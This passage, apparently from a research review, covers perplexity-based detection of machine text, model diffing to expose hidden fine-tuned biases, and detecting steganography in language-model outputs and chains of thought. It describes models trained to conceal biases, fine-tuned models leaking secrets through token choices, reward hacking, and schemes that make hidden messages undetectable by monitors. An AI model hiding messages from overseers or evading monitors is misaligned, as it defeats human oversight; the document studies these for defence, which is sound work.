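The top line is the log perplexity, which is the ordinary log loss of the text under the scoring model $q$. The bottom line is the log cross-perplexity, which is what the average surprisal under $q$ would be if the reference model $r$ had chosen each next token. The reference model provides only this baseline for comparison and never scores the words the writer chose.

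Take one position with four possible next tokens. The scoring model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The reference model gives them 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Weighting the surprisals by these probabilities gives an expected cost of

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot 3+\tfrac18\cdot 3 = 2\text{ bits}.$$

A writer adds 1 bit to the top line by choosing the first token and 3 bits by choosing the third. Either choice adds 2 bits to the bottom line.

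Over a whole text, the division corrects for an unusual subject. If a machine's story about a capybara averages 4 bits per token and the models' predictions implied an average of 5, the story scores 0.8. A person's plain account of a train journey scores 1.0 if both its actual and expected averages are 3 bits. Perplexity alone would make the capybara story look more human, because its average is higher. The actual GPT-4 passage scored 0.73, well below the detector's threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

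In tests on news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars flagged over 90% of the texts written by ChatGPT and one in 10,000 human texts. It also flagged about 90% of a large set of GPT-4 answers. Telling Llama 2 to write like a pirate reduced detection by only one percentage point. Hans and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion. They also generated text with models from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about text from current models.

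The score estimates how likely it is that a similar language model would have produced the text, and this explains some of its mistakes. Models have largely memorised the US Constitution, which scores 0.76 and so counts as machine-written, as did two more of the 11 famous texts in the test. Random tokens average about 1.35, further from the machine range than ordinary human prose, which averages about 1. The gibberish that a prompt filter catches would therefore pass as human here. (Researchers have also tried the score on texts that may carry hidden messages.)

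### Essays by non-native writers

People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text easier to predict and can lead detectors to mistake it for machine-written text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and these had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

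The researchers then used ChatGPT to change the essays' wording. The false positive rate for the TOEFL essays fell to 12% after it enriched their vocabulary, and the rate for the American essays rose to 57% after it simplified them. The samples were small and the two groups differed in more than their first language, but this second experiment makes word choice a convincing explanation. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already old.

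Detectors that correct for expected difficulty have done much better. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for learners of English, whether or not the essays' grammar had been corrected.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports a far larger test, using 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, each paired with a professionally edited version. On unedited documents from 2018 to 2022, 13 open detectors had false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Plain log-likelihood under a single model flagged 99.8% of these documents. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, flagged 25.2%, and Binoculars flagged 0.0%.

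Both extremes need care. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.5 for all of them, so a rate near 100% may mean only that 0.5 was a poor threshold for that detector. The sample also contained no machine-written text, and a detector that never flags anything would have matched the perfect result of Binoculars. (One of the three authors works for the company that edited the documents.)

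Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6%, whereas in 2023 more native-sounding wording had lowered false positive rates. The results probably differ because the texts were revised in different ways. ChatGPT's revisions in 2023 used less common words, which raised perplexity, while editors mainly correct and smooth a text, which probably makes it more predictable.

Evidence on commercial detectors is thinner. After the 2023 study, the company Turnitin reported that its own detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, which is below the length it recommends, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for two other products, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays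 from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. Each applicant submits several essays, so the chance of a false accusation is higher per person than per essay. The rate could also be higher among non-native writers even if it is low across all applicants.

The 61% figure therefore describes early detectors and doesn't apply to Binoculars. It is still a reason to be wary of any tool that treats predictable prose as evidence that a machine wrote it.

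### Comparing a text with a shuffled copy

A detector can also use one model and compare two versions of the text. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) shuffle the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence, and measure the perplexity of the original and the shuffled copy with GPT-Neo, a small open model. They reason that language models write text in which each sentence follows closely from the last, so shuffling disrupts it more than it disrupts human writing. In their data, the perplexities of machine texts were close together before shuffling and widely scattered afterwards.

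The detector computes five numbers from the two perplexities, including their sum, difference and ratio. For each number, it has two fitted curves, one for the distribution of values in human texts of that kind and one for machine texts. Each number counts as a vote for the curve that makes it more probable, and the detector classifies the text as human or machine by majority vote.

The table shows the error rates La Cava and Tagarelli measured. The first two columns cover eight kinds of English text from 11 generators. The third column averages over 11 ways of disguising machine text, and the last averages over news articles in 18 languages.

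| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed | Missed after disguise | Missed across 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 82.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% | 32.7% | 58.0% |

On undisguised English, Binoculars missed fewer machine-written texts and the shuffling method raised fewer false alarms. The difference was much larger when letters were replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets. Binoculars then missed 98% of machine-written texts, while the shuffling method missed under 1%. The shuffling method missed 19% of paraphrased texts, compared with 14% for Binoculars. It also missed 15% of scientific abstracts and half of the machine-written texts in Slovenian.

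The fitted curves require samples of known human and machine text, while Binoculars applies one threshold to all text. Good results on Czech or Arabic news also don't show how the method would perform on English written by Czech or Arabic speakers.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of texts. It can give a model habits that its developers did not intend or that somebody has hidden. An auditor can question the model, but has to guess which questions will bring the habit out. Another option is to have a language model compare the answers of the original and fine-tuned versions, though this can only find differences that appear in the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that such a comparison revealed that one model's replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to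 68, but not that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman.

Probabilities can show a change that the answers don't. Suppose that halfway through a sentence about football, the original model gives the word "cake" a probability of one in a million and the fine-tuned model gives it one in ten thousand. Neither will write "cake" there, but the ratio is 100, or 6.6 bits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a way to collect such shifts. With the default settings it works as follows:

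1. Take 1,000 random web texts and run both models on the first 30 tokens of each. This gives 30,000 contexts, and the texts need have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. In each context, subtract the original model's logit for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability.
3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in that context.
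4. Count how many contexts each token appears in, and give the auditor the 100 most frequent.

A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token in that context. For a token $v$ in context $c$, the difference in step 2 is therefore

$$\ell_{\text{fine-tuned}}(v \mid c)-\ell_{\text{original}}(v \mid c)=\ln\frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(v\mid c)}{p_{\text{original}}(v\mid c)}+k(c),$$

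where $k(c)$ does not depend on $v$. Ranking tokens by the rise in their logits is the same as ranking them by likelihood ratio. Words that simply fit the context are likely under both models and cancel, while the count in step 4 favours tokens that rise almost everywhere.

If the fine-tuning covered several subjects, a single list mixes them up. Kocher and colleagues separate them by clustering. They make a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, filled with the rises kept in step 3 and zeros elsewhere. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones. One holds the strength of each topic in each context, and the other holds the weight of each token in each topic. Tokens that tend to rise together end up in the same topic.

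One test of this method used a model that had learned false facts about baking and about comments in Python code. One topic consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, another mostly of programming words, and a third nearly all of fragments in capital letters, left over from headings in the training documents.

### Diluted training data and hidden biases

The main rival method compares activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) average the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. They translate the result into tokens, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations so that the model writes text resembling its training data. With this information and five queries to the models, an AI agent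 identified the fine-tuning's general aim for 91% of 33 test models. Without the information, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 queries.

Kocher and colleagues compared the methods on versions of a small Qwen model trained on false baking advice. The versions differed in how much ordinary text was mixed with the advice, from none to twice the amount of advice. At every level, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens than the activation method, and an agent given Diff Mining's tokens described the fine-tuning more accurately. The comparison covers one subject and one small model. It also used the weaker of two techniques for translating activations into tokens, so the margin may overstate Diff Mining's advantage.

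A harder test used a copy of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Its makers had trained it to act on 52 invented biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and then to conceal that it was doing so. One of these biases was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. In an earlier exercise with the same 52 biases, some teams of human auditors had failed after tens of hours.

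A single pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another bias, ranked fifth. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were variants of "AI", the theme that connects all 52 biases. The tokens found also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and maths problems produced "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

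Finding a third of the biases is a lot for a method that involves no guessing, but matching tokens to biases is easier when the biases are already known. The token "chocolate" gives an auditor a subject to ask about, but the auditor would still have to question the model to learn the rule about recipes. Other tokens, such as "math" and "population", are vaguer, and the list of tokens also includes "for", "in" and "XYZ". Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps of an audit.

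### Whether the test models are too easy

Minder and colleagues regard their 91% result mainly as a warning about the test models, which researchers usually build by fine-tuning on a single narrow subject. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related words more probable in every context, even in a text about football. Real fine-tuning uses more varied data, so this kind of bias lowers the loss less.

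To test whether the activation difference came from overfitting, researchers removed it from three fine-tuned models. All three became worse at predicting the baking-style training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the difference came from overfitting. Broad training for chat left almost no readable trace.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one part in ten. With equal parts, the agents no longer identified the subject reliably. Minder and colleagues therefore recommend mixing as much unrelated data into a test model's training set as possible without losing the behaviour under study. One of the small Llama models did learn the false facts less well when its data were diluted.

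The objection is weaker against Diff Mining than against the activation method, because Diff Mining still worked when the training data mixed two parts ordinary text with one part baking advice. It also found recognisable traces of broader training. In a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". But even the models trained on diluted data had only one unusual subject to find, and the model with 52 biases was also built for an exercise.

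In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) disagree with part of the advice. ("Model organism" is the field's name for such a test model.) They trained models to make biased medical decisions based on a patient's age, sex or race. Mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. It also brought no benefit, because the activation differences already revealed almost nothing about the biases. These models were trained to answer multiple-choice questions, not on thousands of documents about one theme, so the finding limits the earlier advice without refuting it.

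They recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which damaged medical accuracy less than training on model answers did. They also recommend averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In one model with an age bias, a mixture of 80% fine-tuned and 20% original weights kept the bias at full strength and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Unrealistic test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 small models with planted quirks and found that a method for reading tokens from activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. The pattern in their own medical models depended on the bias. Models that had stayed more accurate revealed more about the race bias, while those that had stayed better at conversation revealed less about the sex bias. Auditors therefore can't correct for poor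 test models by assuming that their tools will do somewhat worse in practice.

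## Finding hidden messages from how surprising a text is

Steganography hides a message inside something innocent-looking so that an observer doesn't suspect the message exists. Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence. The standard illustration of steganography is the prisoners' problem, in which Alice and Bob want to plan an escape from jail, but a warden reads everything they send and will act at the first sign of a hidden message.

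The innocent text is the covertext, the hidden message is the payload, and the text that carries it is the stegotext. Older methods alter an existing covertext, for instance by swapping words for synonyms, but a language model can write the stegotext from scratch. The method in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) generates a stegotext directly from a payload of the same length. When there is no existing text to alter, "covertext" means whatever the model would have written without a payload.

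AI systems could use steganography to pass messages to each other without their overseers noticing, and a tampered model could leak secrets in its public replies. A monitor might look for odd wording, because a writer who has to fit in a hidden message is less free to choose the natural word. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked chat models to hide short phrases in answers to ordinary requests. One answer from Gemini 3.5 Flash spells out "serene lakes" in the lengths of 96 words, with even lengths for 0 and odd lengths for 1. It begins "That old union was soon made the first". Those words have 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters, which gives 01110011, the code for "s". The prose is stilted throughout and its perplexity would probably be high, but other schemes leave no such trace.

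### The limit on any detector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as deciding whether a text came from the distribution of covertexts, $P_C$, or the distribution of stegotexts, $P_S$. Cachin measures a scheme's security by the KL divergence between the two distributions, and a scheme is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero.

Let $\alpha$ be a detector's false positive rate and $\beta$ the share of stegotexts it misses. Then

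$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P_C\,\|\,P_S).$$

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between the detector's verdicts on covertexts and on stegotexts. The detector computes its verdict from the text, and no computation can increase the divergence between two distributions.

Suppose the divergence for a whole message is 0.1 bits. A detector that never flags a covertext must miss at least 93% ($2^{-0.1}$) of stegotexts. A detector that may flag 1% of covertexts can catch at most about 10% of stegotexts. At zero divergence, every detector flags stegotexts and covertexts at the same rate, whatever model it uses.

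Small divergences add up over a long text. At 0.01 bits per token, 1,000 tokens give 10 bits. Under the bound, a detector with no false positives could then miss as few as one stegotext in a thousand.

The best possible test compares a text's probability under $P_C$ with its probability under $P_S$. A warden usually has some idea of what ordinary text looks like but doesn't know which scheme the prisoners use, so a perplexity test uses only the probability under $P_C$.

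Cachin also warns that the criterion is only as good as the description of the covertexts. A one-time pad combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit, so the result looks random. If the prisoners normally exchanged random bits, the one-time pad would be perfect steganography. But Cachin points out that no warden would let them exchange random bits.

### What a payload does to surprisal

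Take again the source that emits four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Let the payload be a string of random-looking bits, which is what good encryption produces. Alice could encode it in several ways:

| How Alice picks each token | Resulting token frequencies | Payload bits per token | Average surprisal | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with no payload | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
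| Two payload bits select one of the four tokens | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| One payload bit selects one of the two likeliest tokens | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | infinite |
| The payload is split into the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |

When two bits of a hidden message select one of four tokens, the rare tokens appear too often and the average surprisal rises by half a bit. A perplexity test can detect this if the text is long enough.

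Using only the two most likely tokens lowers the text's surprisal, so a test for high perplexity would not flag it. The text is still easy to detect, because about 99.7% of ordinary 20-token texts contain at least one of the two rare tokens and these stegotexts never do.

The last scheme runs a compression code backwards, turning bits into tokens. The payload 0111100 splits into 0, 111, 10 and 0, which give the first, fourth, second and first tokens. Bob has the same model and turns the tokens back into bits. Random bits begin with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each, so every token appears exactly as often as it would without a payload. The payload replaces the random numbers that the source would otherwise use to choose tokens.

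Real schemes do the same with language models, which normally use random numbers to pick each token. In *SparSamp*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) mix the message with pseudo-random numbers and use the result to sample tokens. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adapts range coding, a classic compression method, and reports zero KL divergence while using around 100% of the model's entropy to carry the message. The method hides up to 1,555 bits per second with GPT-2.

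*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that a perfectly secure scheme cannot hide more bits per use than the source's entropy, which is 1.75 bits per token in the example. A model that always picks its most likely token has no randomness to replace, so its text cannot carry a payload of this kind. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, a way of pairing encrypted payloads with texts that leaves the distribution of each unchanged.

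A scheme can leave surprisal unchanged and still be insecure. In an example from Cachin, covertexts are random bit strings with an even number of 1s, and stegotexts always have an odd number. A scoring model that treats all strings as equally likely gives both the same surprisal, but a warden can detect every stegotext by counting the 1s.

### A claimed minimum cost

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, argues that a payload must always leave a trace in the text's Kolmogorov complexity. An encoder rewrites a covertext $M_1$ into a stegotext $M_2$ that keeps the meaning and carries a payload $P$. The claimed result is

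$$K(M_2)\;\ge\;K(M_1)+K(P)-O(\log n),$$

where $n$ is the combined length of the two texts and $O(\log n)$ is an error that grows no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of $n$. Hiding 1,000 random bits in a text would thus make its shortest description about 1,000 bits longer.

The theorem needs a definition of "same meaning". Shportko counts two texts as having the same meaning if there is some string $S$, the semantic description, from which a program of bounded length can produce each of them. The proof then has six steps:

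1. A fixed program extracts $P$ from $M_2$. Since $M_2$ is computable from $S$, Shportko infers that $S$ is computable from $M_2$. From $S$ one can get $M_1$, so $M_2$ determines both $M_1$ and $P$.
2. The encoder is a fixed program too, so $M_1$ and $P$ together determine $M_2$.
3. $M_2$ therefore has the same complexity as the pair $(M_1, P)$, up to a logarithmic error.
4. The complexity of the pair is $K(M_1)$ plus $K(P \mid M_1)$, the length of the shortest program that prints the payload when given the covertext.
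5. The payload is independent of the covertext, so having the covertext doesn't help, and $K(P \mid M_1)$ is about $K(P)$.
6. Putting these together gives the result.

The inference in step 1 is wrong because $M_2$ can be computable from $S$ without $S$ being computable from $M_2$. For example, a short program can print a book's opening sentence when given the whole book, but no short program can rebuild the book from that sentence.

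The theorem fails along with the proof, because the definition requires only that some $S$ exist. Joining $M_1$ and $M_2$ gives a suitable $S$, so any two texts have the "same meaning". An encoder that discards the covertext and outputs the payload therefore satisfies both of Shportko's conditions, since the payload is recoverable and a suitable $S$ exists. If the covertext and payload are unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits each, the theorem requires the stegotext to have a complexity of nearly 2,000 bits, but this encoder's stegotext has a complexity of only about 1,000.

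Step 5 also describes the payload $P$ as unrelated to $S$, which would rule out this choice of $S$. But $S$ always determines $P$, because $S$ determines $M_2$ and $M_2$ determines $P$. If $P$ is also independent of $S$, it can contain only a bounded number of bits, however long the text is. The theorem would then seem to cover only trivial payloads.

The inequality does hold if the receiver can recover both the payload and the exact original covertext, because $M_2$ then determines both without $S$. Ordinary rewriting doesn't preserve enough information to recover the exact covertext. Suppose a writer flips a coin to choose between two synonyms in each of 100 places. An encoder can replace the coin flips with 100 payload bits. The meaning stays the same, and the text still contains 100 random bits, so its complexity hardly changes.

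*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents perfectly secure systems for sources with limited memory, in which the number of hidden bits approaches the source's entropy. The stegotexts have the same distribution as the covertexts, and hence the same range of complexities, even though nearly all of their information is the hidden message.

### The colour-code experiment

Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, Shportko uses perplexity instead. He measures it with the Binoculars score, which divides a text's surprisal by the surprisal expected from two models' predictions. His proposed measure is the stegotext's score minus the covertext's.

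This difference follows the difference in complexity only if the log loss is close to the true complexity per token of every text, which no model achieves for texts with patterns it can't detect. The two texts must also have the same number of tokens and nearly the same expected surprisal.

Shportko tested the idea with a code that hides three bits in each sentence by assigning the sentence one of eight colours. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each sentence to suggest its colour without naming it. For example, it encoded red by changing "after months of effort" to "after months of bloodshed and effort". The added words break the assumption of equal length. A model that read the rewritten sentences identified the right colour for 95.7% of them.

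The test used 300 texts of one to six sentences from excerpts of the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Shportko compared each encoded text with a language model's paraphrase of it. The mean Binoculars score was 1.649 for the encoded texts and 1.338 for the paraphrases. The paraphrase scored lower in 63.3% of the pairs, and a paired t-test gave $t = 5.11$ ($p < 10^{-6}$).

A t-value grows with the number of texts, so it must be converted to give the size of the effect. Dividing 5.11 by the square root of 300 gives 0.295, so the average shift is about 0.3 standard deviations of the differences between pairs. If the effect were the same, $t$ would be 1.6 with 30 texts, which is not significant, and 51 with 30,000 texts, even though the detector would be no better.

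In practice, a detector also has to score one text at a time, without a paired version to compare. The encoded scores had a standard deviation of 1.23 and the paraphrased ones 0.73, both much larger than the 0.31 gap between the means. If the scores followed bell curves, the AUC would be only about 0.59. The real scores are less regular, with one as high as 14.6, so this estimate is rough. Any threshold that caught most of the encoded texts would also flag a large share of the paraphrased ones.

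The comparison with paraphrases is also a problem, because the theory concerns the original covertexts. A language model that rewrites a text may make it more predictable whether or not the text had a payload. Shportko also cites earlier work in which adversarial paraphrasing raised Binoculars scores, so paraphrasing affects the score by itself. Paraphrasing also did not remove the payload, since the decoder still identified the right colour for 54.8% of paraphrased sentences, against 12.5% for guessing. A better control would be to have the same model rewrite the original sentences without encoding a colour.

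The payloads, which ranged from 3 to 18 bits, were also too small to test the theorem, even if it were true. Two versions of a single sentence have a combined length of over 1,000 bits, so the logarithm in the error term is about 10, and it is multiplied by an unknown constant. The theorem would therefore predict little or no increase in complexity. The observed shift more likely comes from awkwardly inserted words like "bloodshed".

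More restrictive codes can produce a larger shift in perplexity. Shportko reports an earlier effect of 2.23 standard deviations for acrostics, which spell out the payload in initial letters. Perplexity can therefore help detect a clumsy scheme, but this result is little evidence that it would detect schemes that preserve the model's probabilities.

### Detectors in current use

Most detectors of hidden messages in text are classifiers trained on examples of covertext and stegotext. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 detectors and 148 ways of hiding messages. Many of the newer classifiers build on BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads whole sentences at once. Only five of the 60 can use a current large language model. One approach fine-tunes an open model to tell covertext from stegotext, and another gives ChatGPT up to 32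 labelled examples and asks it to classify a new sentence.

The survey collects published methods without testing them against each other, so it can't show which detector is the most accurate. Of the 60 detectors it covers, researchers tested 46 on a collection of tweets, 43 on film reviews and 31 on news articles. Researchers who design new hiding schemes most often test them against five classifiers from 2019 and 2020.

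The usual test compares covertexts, which are human-written sentences from one of these collections, with stegotexts that a language model generates by continuing the sentences' opening words. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising machine writing, without detecting the payload. That would be little use for monitoring a chat model, because its innocent replies are machine-written too. A fairer test would compare stegotexts with ordinary output from the same model, given the same prompts.

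Trained classifiers are a reasonable choice against known schemes that distort a model's probabilities, if the monitor can generate training examples. Statistical checks can also find messages hidden in unusual spacing, punctuation or fonts. The survey lists four recent methods that leave the model's distribution unchanged at every step. If Alice implements one of them exactly, Cachin's bound implies that no detector can work from the text alone.

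Real implementations are rarely exact. Tailor and colleagues cite recent work that detects supposedly secure schemes by the statistical traces that limited numerical precision leaves. Yan and colleagues note that stegotexts in current experiments usually stop abruptly once the payload is finished, which looks unnatural. The guarantee also applies only when the text is compared with the model's own output. If the warden expects letters in Alice's own words, he could catch her with a detector of machine-written text.

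Researchers commonly report the perplexity of their stegotexts and treat a lower value as a sign that the message is better hidden, but text that is too predictable also stands out. Some therefore report the difference in perplexity between stegotext and covertext. Even if that difference were zero, a detector could use other statistics, as with the strings that have an odd number of 1s.

Trying to decode the message is not a reliable check either. In 168 of their 7,200 texts, Tailor and colleagues could reconstruct the hidden phrase with a fixed procedure although the model meant to decode it had failed. (Another approach measures how much more a text helps its intended recipient than it helps an observer, a difference known as the steganographic gap.)

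### Secrets in a fine-tuned model's replies

A monitor may not know the covertext distribution. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies an attacker who fine-tunes a model to leak secrets from its prompts. The attacker divides the model's tokens into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1. The model learns to write a fluent reply in which each token comes from the half that matches the next bit of the secret. Anyone who knows the division can read the secret from the published reply.

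Comparing the model's output with the original model's may not reveal the attack, because harmless fine-tuning also changes perplexity and KL divergence. In most of the tests by Westphal and colleagues, the attacked model's changes stayed within the range they consider typical of heavy fine-tuning. The right comparison would be with a model that had the same fine-tuning without the attack, which the owner doesn't have.

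Westphal and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to predict the secret from the models' activations. The classifiers generally did better on the tampered models than on the originals, especially in the last layers. This held even for some models whose replies could not be decoded. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider who sees only the replies cannot use it.

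## Measuring what a reader can use in a text

Cachin's limit on detectors assumes that the warden knows what innocent text looks like. When the suspect text is a language model's reasoning, nobody knows this. An auditor can instead measure how much the text changes what its readers predict or decide.

### Why overseers read a model's reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can check this reasoning for an intention to misbehave. They warn that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

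The overseer is usually another language model, which reads the monitored model's reasoning, actions or both and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. OpenAI uses such monitors to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. According to *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), monitoring the reasoning works better than monitoring actions alone, and longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

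A model could defeat this kind of monitor by hiding content in its reasoning. It would then be both the sender and receiver of the message.

### No sample of innocent reasoning

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the classical test becomes circular here. To collect a sample of reasoning without hidden content, a researcher would first have to know which passages contain it, which is what the test is meant to determine. A sample from another model is a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods.

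Researchers have therefore relied on whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible to another model. This check can miss a hidden message that reads like normal prose, and it can flag strange wording that is a harmless leftover from training. For example, one passage by OpenAI's o3 model contains odd words that could be a code or an accident, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues propose an alternative based on the purpose of hidden messages. To be useful, a hidden message must eventually affect what its reader does, as when prisoners pass notes to plan an escape. An auditor can therefore show the same text to a reader who knows the code and to one who doesn't, and compare how much it helps each of them. In principle, this works even against a perfectly secure scheme for hiding messages.

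### Replacing log loss with a task score

Usable information, as Xu and colleagues defined it, is the fall in log loss that a text makes possible for a class of readers. The generalised version lets the auditor choose the score. Let $X$ be a question, $Y$ its true answer, $Z$ the reasoning and $\mathcal V$ a class of readers. A reader $d$ gives a response, and $u$ is the score for that response when the truth is $Y$. Generalised usable information is the gain in the best achievable average score:

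$$I^u_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y\mid X)=\sup_{d\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[u(Y,d[X,Z])\big]-\sup_{d\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[u(Y,d[X])\big].$$

If the response is a set of probabilities and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, the measure is the same as the original definition. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the measure is the rise in accuracy.

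Log loss requires a full set of probabilities from every reader, and Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues think comparing these across models is brittle and sensitive to style. For example, one model might usually answer "heads" and another "The coin shows heads". The second model gives "heads" alone a low probability even when it has the right answer. Overseers also tend to care about accuracy, or the share of bad cases they catch, rather than log loss.

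Accuracy is a coarser measure than surprisal. A text that raises a reader's confidence in the right answer from 55% to 95% cuts surprisal by 0.79 bits but doesn't change accuracy.

### The steganographic gap

The receiver is the model that may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain from the text minus the sentinel's:

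$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}}(Z\to Y)-I_{\text{sentinel}}(Z\to Y).$$

Suppose the question is whether a coin ended up heads or tails, and both models are right 50% of the time without the reasoning. With the reasoning, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel cannot use three-quarters of what the receiver can use.

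The gap depends on both models' baseline scores. If a text raises a strong receiver's score from 80% to 90% and a weak sentinel's from 40% to 70%, the gap is 10 − 30 = −20 points. It is negative even though the receiver scores higher both with and without the text, because the sentinel had more room to improve.

In the experiments, both models had to answer immediately, with and without the reasoning. An auditor needs to replay the text to each model and check the responses somewhere safe, and written reasoning allows both.

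### Tests with ciphers and codewords

Current models are not very good at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning. In the simplest test, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote reasoning for school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and coin-flip puzzles. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel saw a copy with some words in Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

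When the same model filled both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all words enciphered. A sentinel with 3 billion parameters produced negative gaps when few words were enciphered, for the reason in the example above. The receiver never had to decode anything, so this test checks that the measure behaves sensibly but provides little evidence about whether it can detect a real code.

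The next test used three models. Two had learned codewords through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The first wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the second could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The third used no codewords.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | None | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | None | 0.70 |
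| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |

When receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero. In each of the last two rows, the sentinel lacks two of the receiver's codewords, yet one gap is more than twice the other. An auditor therefore can't predict the gap by counting the codewords a sentinel lacks and has to test what the sentinel can do.

The most realistic test used GPT-4.1, which the team fine-tuned on 2,000 to 6,000 samples of enciphered reasoning. The model wrote programs containing a backdoor that a secret input would open, and the auditor asked what the secret was. The gap grew with the amount of cipher training for every sentinel, but it was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than on the newer GPT-5. A sentinel from the same model family may be able to decode part of the cipher, or GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have limited its performance.

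Letting a sentinel reason for longer narrowed the gap in the coin-flip test, and the sentinel more often decoded "Sun" as heads. The team also trained a small model to paraphrase the coded reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalizing it for changing the receiver's answers. Its paraphrases nearly closed the gap by making the reasoning clearer to the sentinel.

### What the choice of question decides

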